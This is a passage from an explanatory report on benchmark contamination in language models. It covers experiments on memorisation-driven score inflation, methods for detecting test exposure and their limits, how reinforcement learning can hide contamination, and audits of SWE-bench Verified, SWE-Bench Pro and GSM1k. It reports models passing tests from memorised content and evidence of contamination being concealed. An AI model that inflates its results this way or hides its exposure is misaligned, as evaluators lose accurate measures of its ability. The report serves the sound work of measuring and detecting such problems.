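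The translation experiment also suggests that the gains come mainly from memorisation. Training on example translations can also improve a model's general translation ability, so Kocyigit and colleagues compared the contaminated models' gains on the leaked 2023 test with their gains on a clean test from 2024. When the models had seen both the source sentences and their translations, the average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the leaked test.

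Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model scored 66.0% before fine-tuning, and afterwards it scored 87.9% on the half it had seen and 87.3% on the half it hadn't. Training on rewritten versions of the items raised the score about as much as training on exact copies. The model's score on True Detective, a related test, did not improve. They call this pattern "shallow generalization" because the gain extends to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to other tests. The evidence that it doesn't extend to other tests is weak, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective both before and after fine-tuning.

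The inflation formula also assumes that seeing some items leaves accuracy on the others unchanged, which this result contradicts. Comparing the seen and unseen halves of MuSR gives an inflation of 0.5 × (87.9 − 87.3) = 0.3 points, but the whole score had risen by 21.6 points. The formula is only reliable if *a* comes from a model that saw none of the test.

The contrast with MATH may be partly because Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on step-by-step reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and Olmo 3 was already capable enough to benefit. The same method gave mixed results elsewhere. On MBPP, exact copies added 16.6 points on seen items but only 2.4 on unseen ones. Rewritten versions added 8.7 points on seen items and 7.2 on unseen ones, and also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. At least some of the gain from the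 rewritten versions looks like ordinary learning.

The post-training method also matters. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, supervised fine-tuning increased the contaminated models' advantage on the leaked tests and left it unchanged on comparable clean ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, increased it on both, though less on the clean tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items also gave the models good practice in the exact format of the test.

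### Why does paraphrasing remove the gain in one experiment and not in another?

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tests the effect of exposure using tasks that no model could have seen before. Each task gives the model a short program with one missing value, four candidates for that value, and an arbitrary key. A private registry links the key to the correct value, which the model cannot work out from the task alone. Without access to the registry, the model can only guess, so it should score 25%. Singh first ran every program with all four values to confirm that exactly one passed all the hidden checks.

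Singh used 2,048 of these task families, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. For each combination of programming language and base model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B), Singh trained a pair of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. One adapter in each pair was trained on the registry entries for half of the families, with each training record repeated 32 times, and the other was trained on the remaining half. Every task therefore had one exposed adapter and one unexposed adapter, so the seen items were no easier than the unseen ones.

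| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

These gains are modest for so much repetition. If the exposed adapters guessed on every entry they hadn't memorized, they had memorized between about 4% and 14% of the entries. The exact size of the gains depends on Singh's settings, such as Gemma's temperature, which was 1.8 on SQL and 0.7 on Python.

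Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the gains, whereas in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment it eliminated them. The results differ mainly because the rewording in LeakScale kept the key that a model could use to recall the threshold. For example, a LeakScale task might ask for all records whose value is at least the threshold registered under key K-417, where the correct threshold is 7. The paraphrased task uses other words, and the renamed one calls the field "metric" instead of "value". Both still show K-417, and the threshold is still 7, so memorising the link between the two is enough to solve either version.

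A MATH problem has no such key. The small models had memorised long passages that followed a particular wording, and when that wording changed they couldn't reproduce the passage, even though its answer was still correct. For problems whose numbers had been changed, the memorised answer was also wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of material in the same experiment, and their results provide some support for this explanation. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions couldn't answer the originals, but models trained on paraphrased biographies, which have a stable key in the person's name, could supply personal details in response to new queries.

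The key can't be the whole explanation, because renaming the fields cut the gain by about half or more in two of the four LeakScale cases. Some of what the adapters had learned must have depended on how the task looked. The models also differed greatly in size, and Singh exposed them during fine-tuning instead of pre-training. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a 13-billion-parameter model gained more than 20 points after training on rephrased benchmark questions, with no artificial key. A capable model may recognise a question by its meaning. The LeakScale result therefore shows that a memorised fact can survive rewording, but it doesn't show how often memorised answers to ordinary test questions do.

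### What can small models tell us about frontier models?

Larger models usually gain more from the same leak. In the translation experiment, leaking whole sentence pairs inflated the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points, compared with about 9 for the 1-billion-parameter model. On average, the larger model's inflation was 2.5 times as large. Bordt and colleagues found that four copies added 5 points for a 124-million-parameter model and 20 for a 1.6-billion-parameter model when both trained on the same 7 billion tokens. If this pattern held for the best current models, which are far larger, their scores would be the most inflated.

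But developers also train larger models on more text, so leaked test items make up a smaller share of it. When Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training data together, they found no clear trend. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, larger models lost their advantage from contamination more readily when they trained on extra fresh data. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that the trend they found may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters.

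The numbers of copies in these experiments don't apply directly to models like Llama 3 either. Bordt and colleagues report that Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The largest of Schaeffer and colleagues' models began to recite solutions when copies of the MATH test made up 2% of its training text. If that share were all that mattered, Llama 3 would need more than 200,000 copies of the test to do the same. Larger models memorise from fewer repetitions, so the real threshold is probably far lower, but none of these experiments can show what it is.

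A frontier model can also solve many test problems without help, unlike the small models, which leaves less room for inflation. But it might use a partly memorized solution as a hint and work out the rest, which a 344-million-parameter model can't do. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe this interaction. In the translation experiment, even 100 copies barely raised scores for Yoruba and Wolof, two languages that the researchers had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data. This suggests that a model needs some ability before a leak helps at all. Inflation may therefore be largest for models that can nearly solve a problem, but nobody has tested this across the full range of ability.

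These experiments show that exposure can inflate scores substantially, and they identify conditions that increase or reduce the inflation. They don't provide a figure to subtract from a frontier model's score. A developer could get closer to such a figure by saving a copy of its model partway through training and continuing training from that copy twice, once with the test items and once without them. Kocyigit and colleagues used this method to cut their training costs by more than half. The method would still measure only the effect of a leak the developer had chosen, not the amount of accidental exposure.

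## Can an outsider tell whether a model has seen the test?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model has seen a test, but they can rarely show that it hasn't. Their options depend on what the developer provides. Some open models come with their training data, which anyone can search. Other models output the probability they assign to each token of a text, while many commercial models return only their answers.

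### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both a test item and the training data. Developers have used very different rules for how much overlap makes an item contaminated, so one company could flag an item that another would consider clean. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these rules. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged any item that shared at least one n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13. For GPT-4, it searched for three random 50-character strings from each item. Google flagged an item for PaLM if more than 70% of its n-grams appeared in the data, and Meta allowed a few mismatched tokens for Llama 2.

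Many of these rules give each item a score from 0 to 1 and flag it above some threshold. Suppose a 40-token item contains three separate 8-token phrases that occur in the training data, each on a different web page. A rule that counts every matched token gives it 24/40, or 0.6. A rule that counts only the longest match gives it 8/40, or 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first rule flags the item, and the flag is probably a mistake, because finding three stock phrases on unrelated pages is not the same as finding the question. Mathematical word problems contain many such phrases, and one example from the study is "a mosaic with chips of".

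Singh and colleagues use a method called ConTAM to choose between rules by checking whether models score higher on the items each rule flags. They define the estimated performance gain as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean items. If a model gets 70% on 1,000 items but 64% on the 600 clean ones, the gain is 6 points. They then divide the gain by a standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of clean items. In this example, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3)/√600, or about 1.9 points, so the gain is 3.2 standard errors. For each model and benchmark, they use the threshold that makes this ratio largest.

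Singh and colleagues compared four rules for detecting benchmark items in training data, using 13 benchmarks and 7 models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from Pythia, a family of open research models. Counting only the longest match worked best overall. It detected a significant gain from contamination on 10 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, where the other three rules detected none. Requiring matches longer than 8 tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, made the search miss items that mattered. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They conclude that many developers' reports had underestimated the effect of contamination.

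Overlap did not always raise scores. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the rules flagged up to about half of the items, but no model scored significantly higher because of the overlap.

The estimated gain also does not measure inflation. In the example above, the model solves 79% of the flagged items and 64% of the clean ones. If the flagged items are easier, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with Codeforces problems, the same 6-point gain could appear without inflation. Choosing the threshold with the strongest difference also favours differences that are partly due to chance.

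A long exact match between a test question and the training data proves that the text was there, though the model may since have forgotten it. If a search finds no match, the question may still be there in different words, because a paraphrase can break up every long match and a translation may share no wording with the original. For example, a search for the English GPQA-Diamond questions would not have found the German versions that one developer used by accident. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. Several members of the ConTAM team worked at Meta, and they could search Llama 1's training data.

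### Reading the token probabilities

Without the training data, an outsider can examine how well the model predicts the test. Pre-training raises the probability of the text it uses, so text that a model has seen should contain fewer surprises. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, look only at the most surprising tokens. Their measure, Min-K% Prob, takes the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

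Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only those E tokens, and each probability depends on the tokens before it. Shi and colleagues use k = 20, so in a ten-token sentence only the two least probable tokens count. A sentence in which those two tokens have probabilities of 1% and 4% scores −3.9, and one in which they have probabilities of 20% and 30% scores −1.4. With a threshold of −2, the tester would classify only the second sentence as seen. The method is based on the idea that new text nearly always includes a few words to which the model gives a low probability.

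Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the simpler method of averaging over all the tokens. Paraphrasing the articles hardly changed the result; for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.74. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models.

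But the seen articles in this experiment came from before 2017, and the unseen ones described events from 2023 onwards. An older model would assign low probability to new names and events anyway, so the detector may partly have been picking up the articles' dates. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Duan and colleagues that such detectors perform near chance on individual texts from real pre-training data. When Lau and colleagues tried to separate whole datasets instead, Min-K% Prob averaged only 0.60.

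A high score therefore shows that a text is unusually predictable, but the model may never have seen it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to misclassify new text made of common words as training data. Later versions adjust for this, but the best known, Min-K%++, needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which closed models don't provide. *Gap-K%* (2026) introduces another refinement but still tests it on old open models such as Pythia and the first LLaMA.

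Fine-tuning is a more serious obstacle than paraphrasing. In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on the test questions and answers of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. They used additional pre-training for one copy and supervised fine-tuning for the other. They then used Min-K% Prob to try to distinguish the leaked questions from others in the benchmark.

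| Stage at which the test leaked | Accuracy on the test | AUC of Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 52.8% | 0.53 |
| Pre-training | 76.8% | 0.89 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.8% | 0.54 |

The leak during fine-tuning added 17 points to the score, but the detector did no better than it had on the clean model. A second method, which compares the average loss on the two sets of questions, also failed. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning trains the model only on the answer, which here is very short, so the model can learn it without getting noticeably better at predicting the question. The copy that saw the test in pre-training was later fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, but its exposure was still easy to detect.

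### Testing the order of the questions

With the methods described so far, we can't calculate how often they would wrongly flag a model that hasn't seen the benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for which we can. It uses the fact that a benchmark's questions usually circulate in one fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order.

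The tester joins the questions in their published order into one long text, computes its probability under the model, and does the same for m random shuffles of the questions. If b of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 999 shuffles, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1/1000 if none are more probable than the published order, and 31/1000 if 30 are.

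A p-value of 1/1000 means that an unexposed model would produce a result at least this extreme about once in a thousand tests, not that the model has a 99.9% chance of being contaminated. Someone who checks 1,000 clean model-benchmark pairs should expect about one such result.

With m shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so stronger evidence takes more shuffles. Oren and colleagues reduce the number needed by cutting the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffling only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Small positive differences in most blocks add up to strong evidence. For one benchmark, this version gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which would have taken about 50 billion shuffles with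 the basic test.

To try out the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They also checked four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

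A positive result from this test is much stronger evidence than one from Min-K% Prob, provided that the order of the examples is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues ensured this in their experiment by shuffling each test set before training. The order in published benchmarks may not be arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to released models with about 7 billion parameters, using a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Gemma. One of the datasets it flagged was XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If those questions are adjacent in the file, even a model that was never trained on XQuAD may assign a higher probability to the published order, because each question helps to predict the next. The models may well have seen XQuAD, but this test alone can't show that they did.

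A negative result is weak evidence that the model has not seen the questions. The test checks for a benchmark file that entered the training data whole and in order. Shuffling the questions, which fine-tuning software routinely does, removes the signal. The test also misses questions that reached the model one at a time, through blogs and quizzes, because they were not in the published order.

### Asking the model for the test

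Shi et al. and Oren et al. call their methods black-box because they don't use the model's weights, but both need token probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold. The simplest probe that needs only text gives the model the beginning of a test item and asks it to continue. Another hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks for the missing text. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the item. Singh et al. describe a third probe, by Golchin and Surdeanu, in which the model must pick the original item from several rewritten versions.

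If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt, it almost certainly saw that passage in training. OpenAI relied on such evidence when it probed models for exposure to SWE-bench Verified. Short or formulaic text is much weaker evidence, since a model can predict a standard line of code without having seen the file. The probe also can't show whether the text came from the benchmark itself or from a web page that the benchmark's writers copied.

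A model's failure to recite a test is weak evidence that it has not seen the test. A model can carry a measurable trace of a test long before it can recite it, as Schaeffer and colleagues' models did with MATH, and post-training can make a model less likely to recite what it has memorised. Lau and colleagues tested a version of the continuation probe on 11 open base models, giving each model 50 tokens and checking how much of the next 50 it reproduced. The probe distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.73.

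Their own method requires the model to predict only one token at a time. The model predicts a token in a document twice, first from the preceding text alone and then with excerpts from similar documents added before it. The excerpts often correct wrong predictions in an unfamiliar document, but in a memorised one they more often disrupt correct predictions. The contamination score is the share of changes that make the prediction worse. In one patent from the training data of a small Pythia model, the excerpts improved the prediction at 2 positions and worsened it at 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they improved it at 10 and worsened it at 1, for a score of 0.09.

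Only about a tenth of positions change, so the researchers select 16 promising ones in each document. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 requests. The method reached an average AUC of 0.95 on the open base models, and the signal mostly remained after post-training. Dates may again explain part of this success, because the unseen datasets are all newer than the models' training data.

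The method did not work on the five commercially served models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied like an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the correct next token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate older datasets from ones created in 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models, even though copies of its questions have been online for years. Lau and colleagues think the signal shrinks because strong models already predict such text almost perfectly, so the excerpts can change few predictions. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

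Benchmark designers can make contamination easier to detect by planting marked items in a test before releasing it, as *DyePack* proposes. Each item pairs a trigger with a randomly chosen target answer, and only a model that trained on the test should have learned the pairing. With five triggers and ten equally likely targets for each, a model that hasn't trained on the test has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching at least four. Singh used similar reasoning in LeakScale. This method doesn't require token probabilities, and it lets the designer calculate the rate of false accusations. However, marked items can't be added to copies of a benchmark that are already in circulation, and a developer who finds and removes them can still train on the rest.

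### What reinforcement learning hides

Developers of reasoning models typically fine-tune them on worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* examines how this training affects the evidence of contamination. The researchers added half the questions from six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with solutions written by a stronger model. This raised the average score by 8.8 points over fine-tuning without those questions. They used ten detectors to try to distinguish the included questions from the other half.

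Before reinforcement learning, several detectors worked fairly well. The best, LiRA, had an AUC of 0.89, although it assumes that the tester can obtain data like the model's training data. A detector based on average loss reached 0.75. After brief reinforcement learning on clean problems, LiRA fell to 0.80 and the loss detector to 0.61. After 156 training steps, still few for an advanced reasoning model, the loss detector and Min-K% Prob performed close to chance.

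The contaminated model's scores stayed inflated after the evidence of contamination disappeared. The paper estimates the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but this compares the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model that had also gone through reinforcement learning averaged 40.5%, against 45.6% for the contaminated one, so about 5 points is a fairer estimate.

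The paper attributes the concealment to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model from its previous version. According to its analysis, clipping makes the model's confidence rise faster on correct answers to unseen questions, where there is more room for improvement, until seen and unseen questions look alike. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the loss detector's AUC fell by 14 points on a 100-point scale with clipping on, but by only 2 with it off. Clipping is standard in many reinforcement learning algorithms, so a developer could hide contamination without intending to.

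Detection was even harder when the leak came after reasoning training. The researchers fine-tuned finished reasoning models on half of each benchmark, again with worked solutions. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but none of the ten detectors had an AUC above 0.63. The model had also become more confident on the unseen half, which resembles the broad gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR. A detector that relies on a difference between seen and unseen questions can't work if the model has learned something that applies equally to both.

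Test questions can also enter a model's training during reinforcement learning. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why older detectors find so little evidence of this. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning train the model to give high probability to particular text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solution and is rewarded if the final answer is right, so it has no reference text to memorise.

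Tao and colleagues included half the problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two sets of logic puzzles in the reinforcement learning of two 7-billion-parameter models, then tested whether detection methods could identify those problems. Min-K% Prob had average AUCs of 0.49 and 0.42, where 0.5 is chance, while their own method, Self-Critique, had 0.70 and 0.64. In Self-Critique, the model solves a problem, then is shown its solution and asked for a different one. The method compares the two solutions by their token-by-token pattern of entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Very similar patterns suggest that training has fixed the model on one route to the answer.

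Self-Critique still makes many mistakes, and each AIME result rests on only about 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, so its AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Self-Critique also needs token probabilities, though only for the three most likely tokens at each step. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) argue that both probability and entropy are unreliable after reinforcement learning, and look for contamination in the model's internal layers instead. They report better results than detectors that use only outputs, but their method requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

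This kind of exposure may also do less damage, since a short period of it did not inflate scores in the *Fragility* experiments. Contaminated fine-tuning followed by clean reinforcement learning is more worrying, because much of the inflation remains while the contamination becomes harder to detect.

Lau and colleagues' finding that post-training mostly preserves the signal doesn't contradict this. They looked for traces of pre-training data in open models post-trained with supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns from preferred answers. They did not test reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions.

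### From detection to the score

A negative result from an insensitive detector is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a benchmark. In Lau and colleagues' comparison, Min-K% Prob detected just 13.4% of seen datasets when set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen ones. If a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has seen a benchmark, a negative result from this detector lowers the probability only to 0.866/(0.866 + 0.95), or 48%. Lau and colleagues' own method detected 89.3% at the same setting, so a negative result would lower the probability to about 10%. But the 89.3% figure comes from open base models, and the method failed on commercial ones, so testers can't assume the same sensitivity there.

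Even a sensitive detector can catch only some of the ways answers reach a model. For example, it can't show that an agent looked up the answer during the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It recommends that auditors record what they searched for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and how often it raises false alarms. Without these details, a developer's statement that it "found no contamination" means little.

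A positive result doesn't show how much the score was inflated either, because detectors measure how visible the exposure is. In the *KIEval* experiment, a leak during pre-training raised accuracy by 24 points and was easy to detect, while one during fine-tuning raised it by 17 points and went undetected. The p-value of the order test doesn't measure inflation either. It shrinks as the benchmark gets longer, even if the model's bias toward the published order stays equally slight, and a model can memorize the order of the questions without having learned the answers. For a released model, the closest substitute for a score without the exposure is its score on a newly written test of the same kind and difficulty.

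## How inflated are the scores of released models?

Outsiders can only estimate how much exposure to test questions has raised a commercial model's score. On grade-school mathematics, the best estimates from 2024 range from about zero for the strongest models of the time to 8 points for some weaker ones. For current models, there is plenty of evidence of exposure, mostly from programming benchmarks, but little evidence of how much it has raised their scores.

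### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the description of a problem in a real software project and the project's code from before anyone fixed it. The model has to change the code, and the harness then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. The programmers who made the original fix wrote the tests to check their own solution, not every possible one.

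Some of these tests rejected correct work, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the review, which became a standard programming benchmark in model launches.

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each problem and that serious faults were found in 59.4% of the 138.

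That percentage applies only to the hard tasks. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the task never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour the description left out. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function together, but the description covers only one. Models that fixed that bug often failed the tests for the other two.

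OpenAI also suspected leakage, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not explicitly mentioned in the task description. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To look for memorised material more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received a task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the model being tested. It could vary its questions and instructions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a model judge rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's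 questions hadn't revealed too much about the task, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

One of the clearest examples came from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5's prompt contained only the identifier of a Django task and a request for the exact description and fix. Gemini's output described the bug, which was that Django's rule for valid usernames accepted names ending in a line break. It also included the fix, which replaces one end-of-text symbol with a stricter one, and gave the right file and line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from a different task. GPT-5.2's example is weaker because the hint it received already described the problem.

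All three models had evidently seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks they remembered or how much this raised their scores. Django's code is public, so they may have learned the fixes from somewhere other than the benchmark. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory could account for up to 6 points on those tasks, plus whatever it added elsewhere, though GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the hidden requirements. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development. These figures don't support a claim that strong, but they are reason enough to stop using the benchmark to rank leading models.

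### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Contamination had been rarer there in the same kind of probing, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports intermediate scores of 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

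The laboratories expressed doubts about these scores when they published them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, marks its SWE-Bench Pro results with an asterisk, and the accompanying note, as quoted by Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reads "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic likewise states that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual edition.

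Neither phrase indicates how large the problem is. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, 5.7 points behind Opus 4.7. Suppose two models could each solve 58.6% of the tasks unaided, and one had also memorised the fixes for a random 14% of all the tasks. Its score would rise by 0.14 × (100 − 58.6), or 5.8 points, enough to account for the whole gap. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the footnotes. Ganhotra wants developers to publish a second score, on the cleaner part of a benchmark, alongside the headline score.

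In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were classed as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

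### Leaks raise scores, but bad tests can do either

When a leak changes a score, it normally raises it, but faulty tests can move a score in either direction. A capable model may fail because the tests are too strict or because the task description is misleading or omits a requirement. An incomplete fix can pass when the tests check too little. For 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, the issue engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

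A model can pass some broken tasks, so a perfect model could score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. The best model scored 80.3%, which is about 587 tasks. The engineers counted roughly 180 tasks with faults that can make correct fixes fail, which leaves 551. Even if the model passed all 551, it must also have passed about 36 of the 180. It could have worked out the unstated requirements from nearby code, guessed them, or remembered them, and the audit doesn't show which.

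Bad tests also make leaked information more valuable. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of which have a hidden requirement that nobody could guess, and two models that can each fix 75% of such problems in real projects. The model that had no exposure to the tasks passes 75% of the 80 sound ones and scores 60. The other model does equally well on the sound tasks but has memorized the fixes for 10 of the flawed ones, so it scores 70. Exposure has inflated its score by 10 points, creating a gap between two equally capable models, yet 70 still understates its ability.

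Outsiders can't use OpenAI's audits to rescore every model on the sound tasks alone because, as Ganhotra points out, the company published its findings without labels for the individual tasks. Removing the broken tasks also wouldn't remove the memorised ones.

### A new test to match the old one

Researchers can estimate inflation by writing a twin test, a new set of questions that matches a public benchmark in style and difficulty. If a model does worse on the twin, exposure to the original is one possible reason. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new word problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of the problems as GSM1k.

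The comparison depends on how closely the GSM1k problems match those in GSM8K. The two sets were matched on the number of steps per problem, and some problems were discarded to make the sizes of the answers similar. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

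| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

For a model that solves about 75% of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A change of 2 points could easily be due to chance, but the large drops are hard to explain that way, especially as nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems.

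The size of the fall also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different example problems and a different answer format. The fall for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the fall for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-Math 7B, which went from scoring 3.1 points higher on the new problems to scoring 6.4 points lower. The new prompt raised its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 76.0%, so its score with the original prompt had evidently understated its ability. The falls are better evidence about groups of models than about any one model.

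The strong models' scores barely dropped, perhaps because developers kept GSM8K out of the training data or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. The second explanation also fits GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems, so even if it had memorised every GSM8K answer, this could have added only about 7 points.

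Leaked questions probably do not fully explain the falls in score. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the relationship was modest. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points even though the model assigned GSM8K's text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, showed minimal inflation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on very similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either practice can make a model score higher on GSM8K than on the other test without any leaked question.

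### What happened to GSM-Symbolic?

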